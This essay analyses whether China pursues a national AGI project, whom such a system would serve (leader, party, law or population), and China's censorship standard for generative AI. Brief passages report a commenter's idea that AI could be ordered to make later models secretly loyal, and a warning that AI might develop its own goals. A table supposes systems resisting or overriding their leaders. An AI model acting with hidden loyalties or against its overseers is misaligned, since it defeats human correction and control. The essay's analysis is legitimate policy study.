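# How authoritarian institutions would shape a national AGI project, and whether its leader could be checked

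## Authoritarian regimes and the idea of a national AGI project

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. It does not yet exist. Companies in the United States and China say they are trying to build it, and governments have begun to treat it as a matter of national power. A national AGI project is an effort to build AGI in which a state directs the aims, the resources and how the AGI is used, whether the work happens in one laboratory or across many firms.

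A national AGI project in a country where citizens cannot vote their rulers out raises the questions of whose goals the system would have and which people or rules could stop the leader from using it as he pleased. China offers the most evidence, because it has the strongest AI industry of any authoritarian state. Russia and the Gulf monarchies are useful mainly for comparison.

### Who rules, and what threatens them

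An authoritarian regime is a political system in which citizens cannot remove rulers through free and competitive elections. *The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) similarly defines it by what it lacks. These definitions don't specify who holds power, so political scientists, following Barbara Geddes, also classify regimes by the group that controls appointments and policy.

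China is a party regime, and more precisely a party-state, because the Communist Party directs the government, courts, army and main firms through its own parallel organisation. Russia under Vladimir Putin is the usual example of personalist rule, in which one leader decides appointments and policy with little restraint from party, army or colleagues. Myanmar, where the army seized power in 2021, is an example of military rule. Saudi Arabia is a monarchy whose royal family fills the top offices and supplies the next king.

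Real countries combine these types. Egorov and Sonin note that China's leadership has removed the limits on the paramount leader's power. Xi Jinping's China now looks like a party regime with a good deal of personalist rule. The balance between the two matters for AGI because a party can in principle refuse its leader's demands, which a personal entourage mostly cannot do.

The political scientist Milan Svolik divides a dictator's problems into two kinds. The problem of authoritarian control is the ruler's conflict with the population, who may protest or rebel. The problem of authoritarian power-sharing is his conflict with the generals, ministers and party chiefs he governs with, who may overthrow him. Allies have been the larger danger. By Svolik's count, cited by Egorov and Sonin, coups removed 205 of 303 authoritarian rulers between 1945 and 2002.

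Measures against one threat can leave the ruler more exposed to other problems. Egorov and Sonin give several examples, including that a competent subordinate governs better but is also better able to betray the ruler, and that censorship keeps citizens quiet but leaves the ruler badly informed. AI bears on both of Svolik's problems, control and power-sharing. A model that scans a country's messages for signs of protest helps a leader control the population. The same model can scan the messages of generals and ministers, which helps the leader rule without sharing power with them.

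### Where goals enter an AI system

Suppose a ministry asks a model to rank threats to "social stability", a stock phrase in Chinese official language. The phrase has no agreed meaning, so although the request sounds technical, people at five different points decide how the model will interpret it.

Governments write national plans long before any model exists. When planners list "social governance" among the uses of AI, that use gets funded, and someone who might otherwise have built a model to forecast floods builds one to rank threats.

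Engineers then choose the tasks and the data. If the data come from police files, petitioners and strikers will appear as incidents, while the officials whose land seizures provoked the petitions may not appear at all. If those officials are missing, the model will have trouble ranking the threat they pose.

Developers settle more of the system's behaviour during training. They may write a model specification, which describes how the system should behave and whose instructions take priority. Human graders, or models standing in for them, score sample answers, and training shifts the model towards answers that score well. If graders reward lists that put "separatism" first and mark down lists that put "official corruption" first, they shape the ranking that every later user sees. Someone who sees only one answer would struggle to detect this.

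Operating instructions are text that the system's operator places before each user's question. Editing them is the easiest way to change the model's behavior. For example, adding an instruction to treat unregistered religious gatherings as high risk can change the model's rankings that same afternoon, without retraining.

Finally, somebody decides who may use the system. A ranked list of threats would serve a different purpose for a provincial police chief than for the leader's private office, where it could name ministers.

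A cruder version of the threat-ranker already exists. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) traces six AI systems used for policing, war, welfare checks and transport through ten stages, from the first idea to current use. One is the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which police in Xinjiang, in western China, use to look for security threats. It combines biometric, medical, utility, location and communications data. Some of the cameras that feed it run algorithms designed to detect Uyghurs, and officials can log religious acts such as a donation to a mosque. But the platform selects people for detention using simple rules, not learned prediction. Officials defined the threat when they chose the indicators, and they did not need a very capable model to act on that definition.

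Moscow's Sfera system shows how much depends on the last decision, about who can use a system. The city introduced it so that metro passengers could pay by face. By 2022 the authorities had detained 141 residents for taking part in protests after the system identified them. Authorities who gain access to a face-matching system can use it this way without retraining it.

These cases are limited evidence about AGI. Neither system is a language model with a specification. Sania and colleagues relied on public, English-language material about systems whose operators hide a good deal, and they looked for features that enable repression, leaving features that might restrain it for later work. They also found some of the same features in democracies, including data-sharing among American police and loose rules for British facial-recognition vans, so regime type alone does not explain what a system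 does.

How many of these decisions a state can keep for itself depends partly on how developers release a model. Anyone can download Kimi K3, a Chinese model with 2.8 trillion parameters. *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (Chen and Gu, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, presents it as one member of a "China team". Whoever downloads such a model writes the operating instructions and chooses the users, but also gets whatever its developers trained into it. At the other extreme, ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* includes a hypothetical scenario in which the best Chinese model stays inside laboratories and ministries and outsiders hear only rumours of it.

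### The case that AGI is a Chinese state goal

All of this would matter most if Beijing were running an AGI project now, and specialists disagree about whether it is. In the Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, Matthew Johnson uses a timeline to argue that it is.

In the New Generation AI Development Plan of 2017, the State Council, China's cabinet, listed research on mathematical models and theory for data-driven general AI. In 2018 Xi told the Politburo, the Party's top decision-making body below its standing committee, that scientists should explore uncharted parts of the field. Local governments then began to mention AGI by name. Beijing's city government issued measures in May 2023 that included exploring "new paths toward AGI", Anhui province adopted a three-year plan, and Shanghai set out subfields in April 2025. That same month, soon after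 the Chinese company DeepSeek had startled the industry with its R1 model, Xi urged the Politburo to win the advantage in AI. In August 2025 the State Council issued its Opinions on the "AI+" Action, a programme to put AI into science, industry, consumption and government, with milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035. Johnson sees frontier research and wide deployment as two pillars of one strategy. On this reading, spending on factory AI does not indicate indifference to AGI.

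The institutes are the most concrete evidence for Johnson's view. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) opened in 2020 with backing from the city and two national ministries. It aims to build general agents with the core mental abilities of a human. Its director, Song-Chun Zhu, is a computer-vision researcher who returned to China from the University of California, Los Angeles.

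Zhu is also chief scientist of a sister institute in Wuhan. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) describes a city-wide programme there with two parts. The first puts AI into the city's industry and laboratories; the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, Huawei and a local development zone announced it in 2021. The second is a "large-scale social simulator", a virtual society of millions of artificial people that officials could use to test policies and get early warnings. Its first version appeared in October 2024. The theory behind it is "embodiment", in which an AI learns by acting in a real or simulated environment, under values its builders put in beforehand. Hannas and colleagues take those values to include the Communist Party's priorities.

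This is close to the threat-ranking example. A related simulator at Tsinghua University has modelled the spread of "inflammatory messages", which required someone to decide which messages were inflammatory. Zhu plays down any link with China's urban surveillance systems.

Wuhan's limited computing capacity is a reason for caution about the city. Its main AI computing centre had 400 petaflops in September 2024, on paper roughly equal to four hundred of Nvidia's H100 chips. Leading American companies were by then training models on tens of thousands of such chips. BIGAI's slogan is "small data, big tasks", and its method may need less computing power, but its researchers have yet to show that the method leads to AGI.

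Johnson's timeline is weakest on the central government, where it most needs strong evidence. Johnson grants that Xi's 2018 speech did not use the term AGI. The passages Johnson quotes from the AI+ Opinions concern scientific models, software agents and "AI-native enterprises", which Johnson calls "AGI-adjacent". At a June 2025 industry ministry meeting, also in the timeline, officials were told to coordinate "general" and "industry-specific" large models. Paired with "industry-specific", "general" most naturally means a model with many uses, as opposed to one for steelmaking. China could follow all of these instructions without coming near AGI.

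### The case that applications come first

Others argue that Chinese leaders want AI mainly for economic growth. An essay from the newsletter *High Capacity*, reposted on Personal Learnings, covers the same material as Johnson and finds that the 2017 plan mentions AGI once, in passing, and that AI+ is about adoption. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) calls the story of a two-sided race powerful but misleading. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) reports that Beijing aims to have an AI industry worth $100 billion by 2030 and to add more than $1 trillion of value in other industries. OODA Loop's *China has a different vision for AI. It might be smarter* reports that Xi has said little about AGI in public and wants the industry "strongly oriented toward applications".

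Part of this argument relies on what the government has not said, which is weak evidence when it publishes so selectively. The argument also assumes that applications can be distinguished from steps towards AGI, which is difficult for robots. *China's Embodied AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes official support for robots as both a commercial policy and a route to AGI. Analysts could therefore classify a subsidy for humanoid robots as either.

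The 15th Five-Year Plan, which Beijing released in March 2026 and which runs to 2030, is a better test than the older texts each side has selected. A Five-Year Plan is the most authoritative development document in the Chinese system, though it is less prescriptive than a Soviet plan. In Brookings' *What to know about China's economic ambitions and Five-Year Plan* (2026), Kyle Chan describes it as a signal of priorities that ministries and local governments turn into their own plans. Any numerical targets in it can count towards an official's promotion, and officials take them very seriously.

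Martin Chorzempa, one of the specialists in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), counted 52 mentions of AI in the new plan, against six in the plan of 2021. The plan barely mentions AGI. Johanna Costigan, another contributor, found one modest line encouraging the "exploration of development pathways toward general-purpose AI", and no mention in the government's work report for 2026, which covers a single year. Some of the dispute over Chinese intentions is about the Chinese term, *tongyong rengong zhineng*. Costigan translates it as "general-purpose AI" because it refers to the range of a tool's uses, whereas American definitions of AGI usually stress human-like intelligence.

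The earlier Party proposals for the plan named embodied AI among the new drivers of growth, alongside quantum technology, nuclear fusion and 6G. AGI is not on the list as reported in ECNS's state-media article *AI push moves innovation into everyday life* (2026).

Johnson is right that AGI has a place in China's national planning. But the line Costigan quotes calls for exploration and sets no target, so no governor's promotion will depend on delivering AGI by 2030.

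### What changed in late 2026

Chinese companies have moved faster than the plan, and the clearest case is Z.ai, the model developer also called Zhipu. In July its founder, Tang Jie, told staff in an internal letter about a "Touch High" plan for AGI research, according to TechNode's *Zhipu AI founder outlines Touch High plan for AGI research* (2026). In September the company said it would put about 60 per cent of the net proceeds of a $5 billion fundraising into its next models and a "fully self-training system", according to CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve*. That article is mainly about a road map for self-improving AI by researchers at ByteDance, Tsinghua, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and elsewhere. By November Tang was calling AI self-improvement a critical path to AGI, as Li (2026) reported in *China's self-improving AI advances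 towards AGI*.

Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, wants to found a long-term AGI organisation in China. NDTV's *Ex-OpenAI Researcher Yao Shunyu Joins Tencent to Lead China's AGI Push* quotes him describing this as a "personal goal" at a company event that local authorities co-hosted and senior Beijing officials attended. The event illustrates the relationship between company and state fairly well, as the ambition came from Tencent's scientist and officials took part.

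The language of China's leaders has shifted too. In September Xi and Donald Trump agreed on a dialogue about the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", though Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, explains that this was simply the name they had settled on for AI. A mid-November article in *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, was more striking. It warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals of its own and threaten human survival. jacquesthibs (2026) collects reactions to the article in *Trump on superintelligence*. Some readers took it as the journal's own opinion and not a change of policy, and it doesn't call for a slowdown. It does suggest that people close to the leadership take the possibility of very powerful AI seriously, but not that the leadership has ordered anyone to build it.

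At a briefing in early December, China's industry ministry focused on the use of AI in factories. Officials said that more than 30 per cent of large industrial enterprises now use AI, according to *Основният сектор на индустрията за изкуствен интелект в Китай*, a report in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa. They also promised support for brain-inspired AI and for "world models", systems that learn how their surroundings behave. Both researchers who want AGI and companies that make warehouse robots would welcome this support.

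### A secret laboratory or a directed industry

There is almost no evidence that China has an AGI project with one site, one budget and one chain of command. People who speak of a Chinese AGI project often picture this kind of programme, by analogy with the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the atomic bomb. *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, by Joe Webster of the Atlantic Council, raises the possibility that a vast military complex under construction near the capital is hiding one. Webster says there is no public evidence of large AI computing facilities there, but adds that a covert programme would hide such evidence. That is true, but it means the absence of evidence can never count against the idea.

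The scarcity of chips and researchers is weak evidence against a secret laboratory at the frontier. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* points out that China remains far behind in advanced chips and memory, and that DeepSeek had about a twentieth as many staff as Anthropic at the end of 2025. A secret frontier laboratory would need a large share of the country's best chips and researchers, and its rivals for both would probably notice they were missing. A smaller secret programme that adapts the companies' models for the army or the security services would be much easier to hide, and no public evidence rules it out.

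The evidence does show that the state steers the industry, largely through financial incentives. Charles Sun writes in the DigiChina forum that the state is "not directing firms to build specific models or adopt particular chips". The finance ministry has proposed a 20 per cent price advantage for domestic products in government purchasing, and subsidies have reportedly cut power costs by up to half for some data centres that run Chinese chips. Z.ai adapted its models to domestic chips before the plan was final, because public contracts more or less required it. Ben Murphy notes in the same forum that the plan even gives leading companies more freedom to choose their technical route on state-funded projects.

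Chinese state-guided funds put more than $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023, according to enikos.gr's *Σι Τζινπίνγκ*, a Greek summary of *New York Times* reporting. RAND, however, attributes most of the sector's growth to innovation at private companies. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* describes the pursuit of AGI itself as a bottom-up movement that is slowly gaining influence among top policymakers.

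China meets some parts of the definition of a national AGI project more fully than others. The state pays for some AGI research outright, at BIGAI and in Wuhan, and influences the whole industry's resources without controlling them. The companies pursuing AGI mostly chose that goal themselves, within limits that officials set. The state has more control over how models are used, since Party bodies supervise the sector and content rules bind the models that companies offer to the public.

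China's current arrangement could become a full national project. On a visit to a Beijing technology park in February 2026, Xi praised the country's ability to concentrate resources on a major undertaking, and the same plan that only "explores" AGI also provides for a national network to pool computing power. If officials reserved that network for one or two developers, or kept the best model off the market, that would be far stronger evidence of a full national project than anything in the current policy texts.

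## Whom the system would serve: leader, party, state or nation

If Beijing did keep its best model for the state, someone would have to specify whom the model obeys. Naming "the Party" would not settle the hardest cases.

The principal of an AI system is the person or body whose instructions and interests its developers build it to serve. The term comes from economics, where a principal, such as a shareholder, delegates work to an agent, such as a manager, who often knows more and may want something different. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, applies the idea to AI and argues that calling a system "aligned" tells us little unless we know whom it is aligned with. Developers can give a system the wrong objective, and its principals can lose track of what it is doing. But a system with neither fault can still serve one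 group at another's expense. For example, the Xinjiang platform may serve the police well, while the people it selects for detention have no say in it.

An AI system can also be designed to consider the interests of people who can't instruct it. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, the American company's published specification for its Claude models, uses the word "principals" only for those whose instructions Claude should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act. These are Anthropic, the businesses that build on Claude, and its users. Claude should also consider other people's interests, but those people can't give it orders. China's 1.4 billion people have no election through which to turn their interests into instructions.

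### Six candidates

A system "aligned with the Party" could serve Xi Jinping personally, regardless of his post, or it could serve whoever holds his office. Xi holds three offices: general secretary of the Party, state president, and chairman of the Central Military Commission, which commands the army. If the system is meant to serve an office, its developers would have to specify which one.

The principal could also be the party organisation, meaning the congress, the Central Committee it elects (about 200 full members), the Politburo, and the rules by which these bodies decide, or it could be the party's ideology, the doctrine that runs from Marx through Mao to "Xi Jinping Thought". The last two candidates are the law and the interests of the population.

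On an ordinary day, loyalty to the leader, the Party, the state or the nation would require the same conduct. The Party's constitution names Xi's Thought as a guide, the state constitution affirms the Party's leadership, and the Party says it represents the people. If an engineer collected ten thousand examples of good conduct from a quiet year, very few would distinguish a model loyal to Xi from one loyal to the Central Committee. Both models would score well in training, and the difference would appear in a crisis, when it might be too late to correct.

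| The system is loyal to | The leader dies | The Central Committee votes him out | He orders the arrest of colleagues against party rules | Official doctrine changes direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The leader as a person | Follows his last wishes or his chosen heir, or stops | Goes on obeying him | Helps with the arrests | Accepts the change if he made it and resists if he did not |
| The office | Waits for the next holder | Obeys his replacement | Obeys, unless the specification limits the office to its formal powers | Accepts what the office-holder announces |
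| The party organisation | Obeys the Politburo and Central Committee while they choose a successor | Stops obeying him | Refuses, and may alert the Central Committee | Accepts the change if the proper party bodies adopted it |
| The ideology | Carries on as before | Backs whichever side keeps closer to doctrine | Helps if it judges the colleagues to be enemies of the doctrine | Resists |
| The law | Treats the vice-president as president, but has no rule for the party post | Treats him as president until the legislature removes him | Refuses unless a competent body has legal grounds | Changes nothing until the legislature amends the law |
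| The population's interests | Backs the successor it expects to govern best, or stays out | Accepts the vote if it expects people to be better off | Refuses unless it expects the public to gain | Judges the new policy by its effects |

Loyalty to the leader personally, or singular loyalty, means openly obeying him ahead of any law or institution, and it causes the most difficulty when he dies. China faced a human version of this problem after Mao's death in 1976. His successor, Hua Guofeng, backed a formula that pledged the Party to uphold whatever Mao had decided and follow whatever he had instructed. Deng Xiaoping and his allies defeated it within about two years. An AGI loyal to Mao, with a perfect record of his orders, would have resisted them much more stubbornly than Hua did.

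From a ruler's point of view, the ideology is the worst choice for the system to serve. In 1978 China's leadership gave up class struggle as its central task and turned to economic growth. A system trained on the official line of late 1976 would have classed Deng as a "capitalist roader", the label used in the Party's campaign against him that year. It's hard to see why any leader who understood this would want the system to serve the ideology, even if he often told engineers to make the model ideologically sound.

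The Party's constitution requires a two-thirds vote of the Central Committee to expel one of the Committee's members, but it lets the Politburo act first between meetings and seek confirmation later. In October 1976 Hua and a few allies ordered the arrest of the "Gang of Four", including Mao's widow, without waiting for a Central Committee vote. The Committee endorsed the result the following July. A system loyal to the party organisation would have had to either refuse to help with arrests that the organisation later approved, or predict the approval and help. If the system were allowed to act on such predictions, a leader could try to persuade it that his colleagues would eventually approve.

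A Central Committee vote to depose the leader would raise a different problem for a system loyal to the law. The Committee can remove the leader only from party posts, while the National People's Congress, the legislature, has the power to remove the president and the chairman of the state's military commission. Until the Congress met and did so, the system would still treat a deposed general secretary as head of state.

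### Writing the choice down

A developer can train a model to serve an office rather than the people in it. Anthropic wants Claude to stop treating a group inside the company as legitimate principals if that group tries to bypass the official processes for deciding how to train and use Claude. A Chinese drafter could copy the clause and replace Anthropic's processes with the Central Committee's. However, Anthropic wrote its document for general-access models and says that some specialised models don't fully fit it. A model for a leader's private office would be very specialised, and the leader would have a strong reason to remove the clause.

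Anthropic also wants Claude to refuse to help anyone seize illegitimate power, including Anthropic. It judges legitimacy by criteria such as fair process, openness, and accountability to elections, courts or a free press. The Chinese state would fail several of these tests by design. If the party wrote a similar rule for its own AI, it would need a different definition of legitimacy, and to write one it would have to decide what the leader may not do.

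The best-developed alternative is to bind the system to the law. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes designing AI agents to obey human laws and refuse illegal acts even when those acts would serve their principals. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) traces the reasoning to the law of agency, under which a human agent must still obey the law, so that an employer can't benefit by having someone else do the harm. Lawfare contrasts these systems with "AI henchmen", which are loyal to their principals and would break the law whenever that served them.

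Law has a practical advantage over morality as the basis for an AI system's specification. LawAI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* points out that law comes from a small set of authoritative texts and that there are established ways to settle what they mean. The second advantage is also a weakness in China, because the legislature's standing committee has the final power to interpret statutes and the Party controls the legislature. The state's anti-corruption commission, which can lawfully detain officials, shares its offices and staff with the Party's own discipline body. A leader who controlled both could break party rules and still give the system legally valid documents.

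Unjust laws are another problem. A commenter on *Law-Following AI 3* objects that a law-following AI in the 1940s would have handed Jews over to the Nazis. Advocates can limit the duty to a core of constitutional and criminal prohibitions, as Lawfare does for government agents, so that the system refuses certain acts but does not set out to enforce every statute. That would slow a leader who wanted to detain his rivals quickly, but it would do little for a dissident whose actions are crimes under the country's own laws.

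A system that serves the population's interests avoids these problems but raises a harder one, which is who defines those interests. If the Party defines them, the system still serves the Party, and if the system defines them itself, no Chinese institution controls it.

### Would an AGI hold the regime's values?

Many people skip the distinctions between leader, party, state and nation. *China Derangement Syndrome*, a forum essay critical of American fears about China, quotes the US senator Ted Cruz as saying that AI will reflect the values of whichever nation wins the race. Applied to China, that argument assumes that the regime has settled values, that those values are included in the AI's specification, that training instils them, and that they persist afterwards.

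The Party's values are less settled than its slogans suggest. In a question on the forum LessWrong, *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* (CCP and USG stand for the Chinese Communist Party and the US government), Tomás B. (2025) asked what it would mean to align an AGI with "Marxism with Chinese characteristics". One commenter, Mitchell Porter, noted that each new party leader has to add something to the doctrine and that factions inside the Party compete much as parties do elsewhere. Another, Jackson Wagner, called Xi a mixed bag. Xi campaigns for "common prosperity" and against corruption, but he also opposes "welfarism", which he thinks makes people lazy. Pursuing common prosperity while avoiding welfarism would give an AGI conflicting guidance on whether to send money to every household.

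The premise holds much better for one narrow value, that the Party should stay in power. Every leader since 1949 has shared it, but the regime is much less settled on what the Party should use that power for.

Whether even that value reaches the specification depends on who writes it. A LessWrong commenter called uugr asked whether an AGI's values would follow national lines, or instead reflect those of the half-dozen people in the room or the whole internet-using public. Another, robo, argued that there is more variation within countries than between them, and that the company that turned out to care most about free software was Chinese. Robo conceded that such differences might average out in a large bureaucracy, but a third commenter replied that no bureaucracy is a random sample of its country. The state can partly address this problem by ordering developers to include a rule, and "never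 weaken the Party's leadership" is much easier to draft as a rule than "pursue common prosperity".

A regime would find it harder to control what a model learns in training than what its specification says. Chinese developers need so much text that they can hardly avoid Western material, and the commenter Hyperion predicted a Marxism with both Chinese and American characteristics. Porter observed that Chinese models already express very Western-sounding attitudes. Anthropic, which has strong reasons to get this right, admits that training may leave a model with mistaken views or harmful values. So a party committee could approve every line of a specification and still get a system that departs from it. Vladimir Nesov went further and argued that alignment science is so immature that the outcome would be roughly the same lottery whichever country built the system. His argument rests on the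 state of the science in 2025. Better training methods would weaken it and strengthen the argument that a regime would instill its own values, because the regime could then do so reliably.

A system's ideology might also not persist. Porter described the historic ideologies as "out of distribution" for a superintelligent AI, a machine-learning term for situations unlike anything in the training data. Marxist doctrine was written for societies that run on human labour, and it gives no obvious instruction for an economy that no longer needs any. A system guided by it would have to reinterpret the doctrine's central concepts, and nobody can predict how.

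The opposite worry is value lock-in, in which whoever controls very powerful AI fixes certain values so that later generations can't change them. What gets locked in depends on whom the system serves. Loyalty to the ideology would freeze doctrine, perhaps against the wishes of the Party's leaders. Loyalty to the party organisation would freeze the Party's hold on power but leave it free to change policy, as it did in 1978. Loyalty to one man would lock in his judgement for as long as he lived, and possibly his last instructions after that.

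Taken together, the four premises are therefore strongest for the survival of Party rule and weak for nearly everything else people might mean by Chinese or communist values.

### Worse ends than an American AGI?

Much of the argument about Chinese AGI is a comparison with American AGI. Tomás B., a citizen of neither country, asked why people treat the American version as obviously better.

Erich Grunewald's reply was the most popular and focused more on institutions than on values. He argued that censorship would make it harder for the world to learn of accidents and reckless decisions in a Chinese project, as it did in the early months of COVID. American courts, journalists and voters might also stop someone who tried to use an early AGI to concentrate power, and China has much weaker equivalents. One commenter objected that leading laboratories publish little wherever they are. That is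 a fair point about research papers, but a whistleblower in China has no free press to contact.

Wagner made a related argument in the longer replies to *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*. If AGI upended ordinary people's livelihoods, American politics could swing quickly, and the country would have a few elections in which to change direction before anyone locked in the long-term future, while China might have none. This is probably the best argument on the American side, because it assumes only that a country able to correct itself will make fewer permanent mistakes, and doesn't depend on guessing what Xi or an American president privately wants.

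It also requires elections to keep working. A commenter called sanyer doubted that they would, since whichever group controlled a superintelligence would gain a decisive advantage over everyone else in the country, and democratic checks would fail. Mako yass replied that a company's researchers would be unlikely to join a plot to exclude the public, and that such a plot would be hard to keep secret. Sanyer answered that AI systems could do the researchers' work, and a chief executive could order those systems to make later models secretly loyal. If sanyer is right, the American advantage lasts only as long as humans are needed to build the system.

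Others compared the two countries' leaders and thought neither much better than the other. Thane Ruthenis argued that earlier American administrations might have kept behaving democratically out of inertia, but that the present one is much more willing to test limits. *China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse*, a LessWrong essay of June 2026, similarly sees little difference between a Chinese victory and an American one, partly because the United States already distributes its great wealth very unequally. The essay also argues that the Party would be more cautious with a system it might fail to control, but its argument about whose ends a controlled system would serve is less developed. When a reader suggested that the Party could use AI to enforce loyalty and ideological conformity better than humans can, the author agreed and called that part of the essay "a little hand-wavey".

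According to a commenter on *Why is it worse for x risk for China to win*, people who think about the very long run usually worry most that the future would be much less valuable under Chinese control, and only secondarily that AI itself would be more likely to take over.

One can hold that concern while granting that AGI might make China rich enough for nearly everyone to live comfortably, and good enough at planning to avoid another Great Leap Forward, Mao's industrial drive that ended in famine. Repression might ease as well. Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* argues that Xi put Uyghurs in camps because he feared a revolt, and that he would have no reason to keep the camps if he controlled a technological singularity, because nobody could revolt against him.

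A ruler who no longer feared revolt would not necessarily ease repression. Fear of revolt can't explain everything the Party forbids. Wagner points out that Xi also restricts video games and boy bands because he finds them decadent, and a ruler secure in power could enforce his tastes more thoroughly than a nervous one. Secure authoritarian regimes have seldom eased repression voluntarily. A ruler whom the public can't threaten may also still fear the officials who share access to his AGI, so he could keep arresting colleagues even after closing the camps.

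Even on the generous assumptions, a state that decides which moral arguments its citizens may hear would correct fewer moral mistakes. Over the past few centuries people have changed their minds about slavery, the position of women and the treatment of animals, usually because a minority was free to say that the majority was wrong. If present values are badly mistaken in a way nobody has yet noticed, the harm from failing to correct them could outweigh all the gains in comfort, and pluralism would be worth having even to someone who cares only about welfare.

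Taiwan shares much of the mainland's cultural inheritance and became a lively democracy, which suggests that the danger comes from one-party rule and has little to do with Chinese culture. An American AGI that answered to a single faction would pose the same danger. The argument also depends on whom the system serves. If it served a party organisation that could still reverse itself, some moral change could come from inside the Party, but a system loyal to a fixed doctrine would block even that.

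### The reply that China's aims are domestic

Many of these fears assume that Beijing wants to run the world. *AI Safety Needs To Get Serious About Chinese Political Culture*, a response to the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, suggests that people who expect a global Chinese dystopia may be picturing the Soviet Union. Its author, who disclaims expertise, thinks China cares mainly about its own security, its territory and its idea of the Chinese people.

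Kang, Wong and Chan (2025) support this view in *What Does China Want?*. They analysed how 12,000 articles and hundreds of Xi's speeches used three phrases: "struggle", "rise of the East, decline of the West" and "no intention to replace the United States". They conclude that China is a status quo power, more concerned with the stability of its regime than with expansion. They argue that its aims are long-standing and limited to borders, sovereignty and foreign economic relations, with Taiwan, Hong Kong, Tibet and Xinjiang at the centre.

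These are public statements, and Gruffydd-Jones (2026), in *Correspondence*, objects that the data show only what China says it wants. Kang and colleagues had anticipated this objection and answered that the words at least show what the leadership wants its own people to believe. Pekingnology's *What Does China Want?* develops this answer, arguing that a government that teaches peaceful intentions to every schoolchild makes it politically harder to contradict them later. The argument has some merit, but it depends on the public's ability to punish a contradiction, and a ruler with an AGI might not need to worry about that. A Pekingnology reader added that rising empires have seldom announced their ambitions and usually talked about protecting trade or recovering lost land.

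Past conduct is better evidence of a state's aims than speeches. *China Derangement Syndrome* notes that China has one foreign military base, in Djibouti, while the United States has more than 700, and that China's only mutual-defence treaty is with North Korea. It also claims that China has never attacked a country it does not border, but commenters pointed to a fifteenth-century expedition to Sri Lanka. Others objected that the essay ignored Taiwan, and that a state could conquer much of the world one neighbour at a time.

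The essay itself concedes the more serious objection, noting that a European in 1895 could have dismissed the United States as a distant country with hardly any army, and would soon have been wrong. Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues (2026), in *Correspondence*, argue that even if China's goals are unchanged, its tolerance for risk has risen with its capabilities. AGI would raise those capabilities far more than a few new warships would, so China's restraint when it was weaker is poor evidence of how it would act with AGI.

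The reply offers little comfort to people living in China, even if it is entirely correct. Kang and colleagues find that regime stability is the central aim of Chinese policy, and it is also the value most likely to carry over from Party doctrine into a working system. An AGI that served this aim faithfully might leave Vietnam and the Philippines alone, but it would work mainly inside China, in places such as Xinjiang and Hong Kong, and among the Party's own officials.

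## Political requirements written into AI models

Chinese rules already require developers to build part of this concern for stability into their products. The rules apply to chatbots and similar services, which are far from AGI. But these rules are the clearest existing case of a ruling party setting objectives for AI, and researchers have tested the resulting products.

### From a legal duty to a pass mark

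The duty comes from the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, issued with other agencies in 2023. Article 4 requires companies to uphold "core socialist values", an official list of twelve virtues that includes harmony, patriotism and democracy. It also lists content that a service must not produce, such as incitement to subvert state power or anything that harms the nation's image, which engineers can test for more easily than a virtue like harmony. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) describes the measures as an extension of social media censorship, in which the state sets the limits and companies monitor and remove content.

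A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, turns the list into numerical requirements. Regulators issued it in April 2025, and it took effect that November. CSET's English translation, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026), notes that the drafters based it on a committee's technical guidance document from February 2024. Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, DeepSeek and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped draft the standard.

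The standard lists 31 risks. Eight are violations of core socialist values, and the others include discrimination, leaked trade secrets and unreliable medical answers. Developers must check for them at several stages.

| What the developer checks | Minimum test | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| A source of training data | A random sample before collection and another after it | At most 5 per cent illegal or "unhealthy" content |
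| Training data after filtering | 4,000 items by hand, and 10 per cent of the data by software | 96 per cent acceptable by hand, 98 per cent by software |
| The model's answers | 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000 | 90 per cent free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model must refuse | 300 questions from a bank of at least 500 | At least 95 per cent refused |
| Questions the model must answer | 300 questions from a bank of at least 500 | At most 5 per cent refused |

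Developers update the question banks monthly and a list of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords weekly. The people who label safety examples for training must pass an assessment, and a second person must approve each example. Once the service is running, the company must screen what users type and suspend those who repeatedly enter prohibited material.

The 90 per cent mark applies to the model's own output before any further processing. On a plain reading, a developer can't pass by putting a filter in front of an unrestricted model. It also can't pass by training the model to refuse everything political, because the questions a model must answer cover China's political system, history and heroic martyrs. The developer therefore has to teach the model an acceptable account of these subjects.

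A standards catalogue, *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025), lists the standard as recommended, not mandatory. Registration gives it force, because under Article 17 of the measures a service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the CAC before launch. By November 2025, 611 services and 306 apps had registered, according to the research institute CEIAS. Companies that break the rules face penalties under other laws, including the Cybersecurity Law. Some of those penalties rose in January 2026, according to Wang's *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* (2026).

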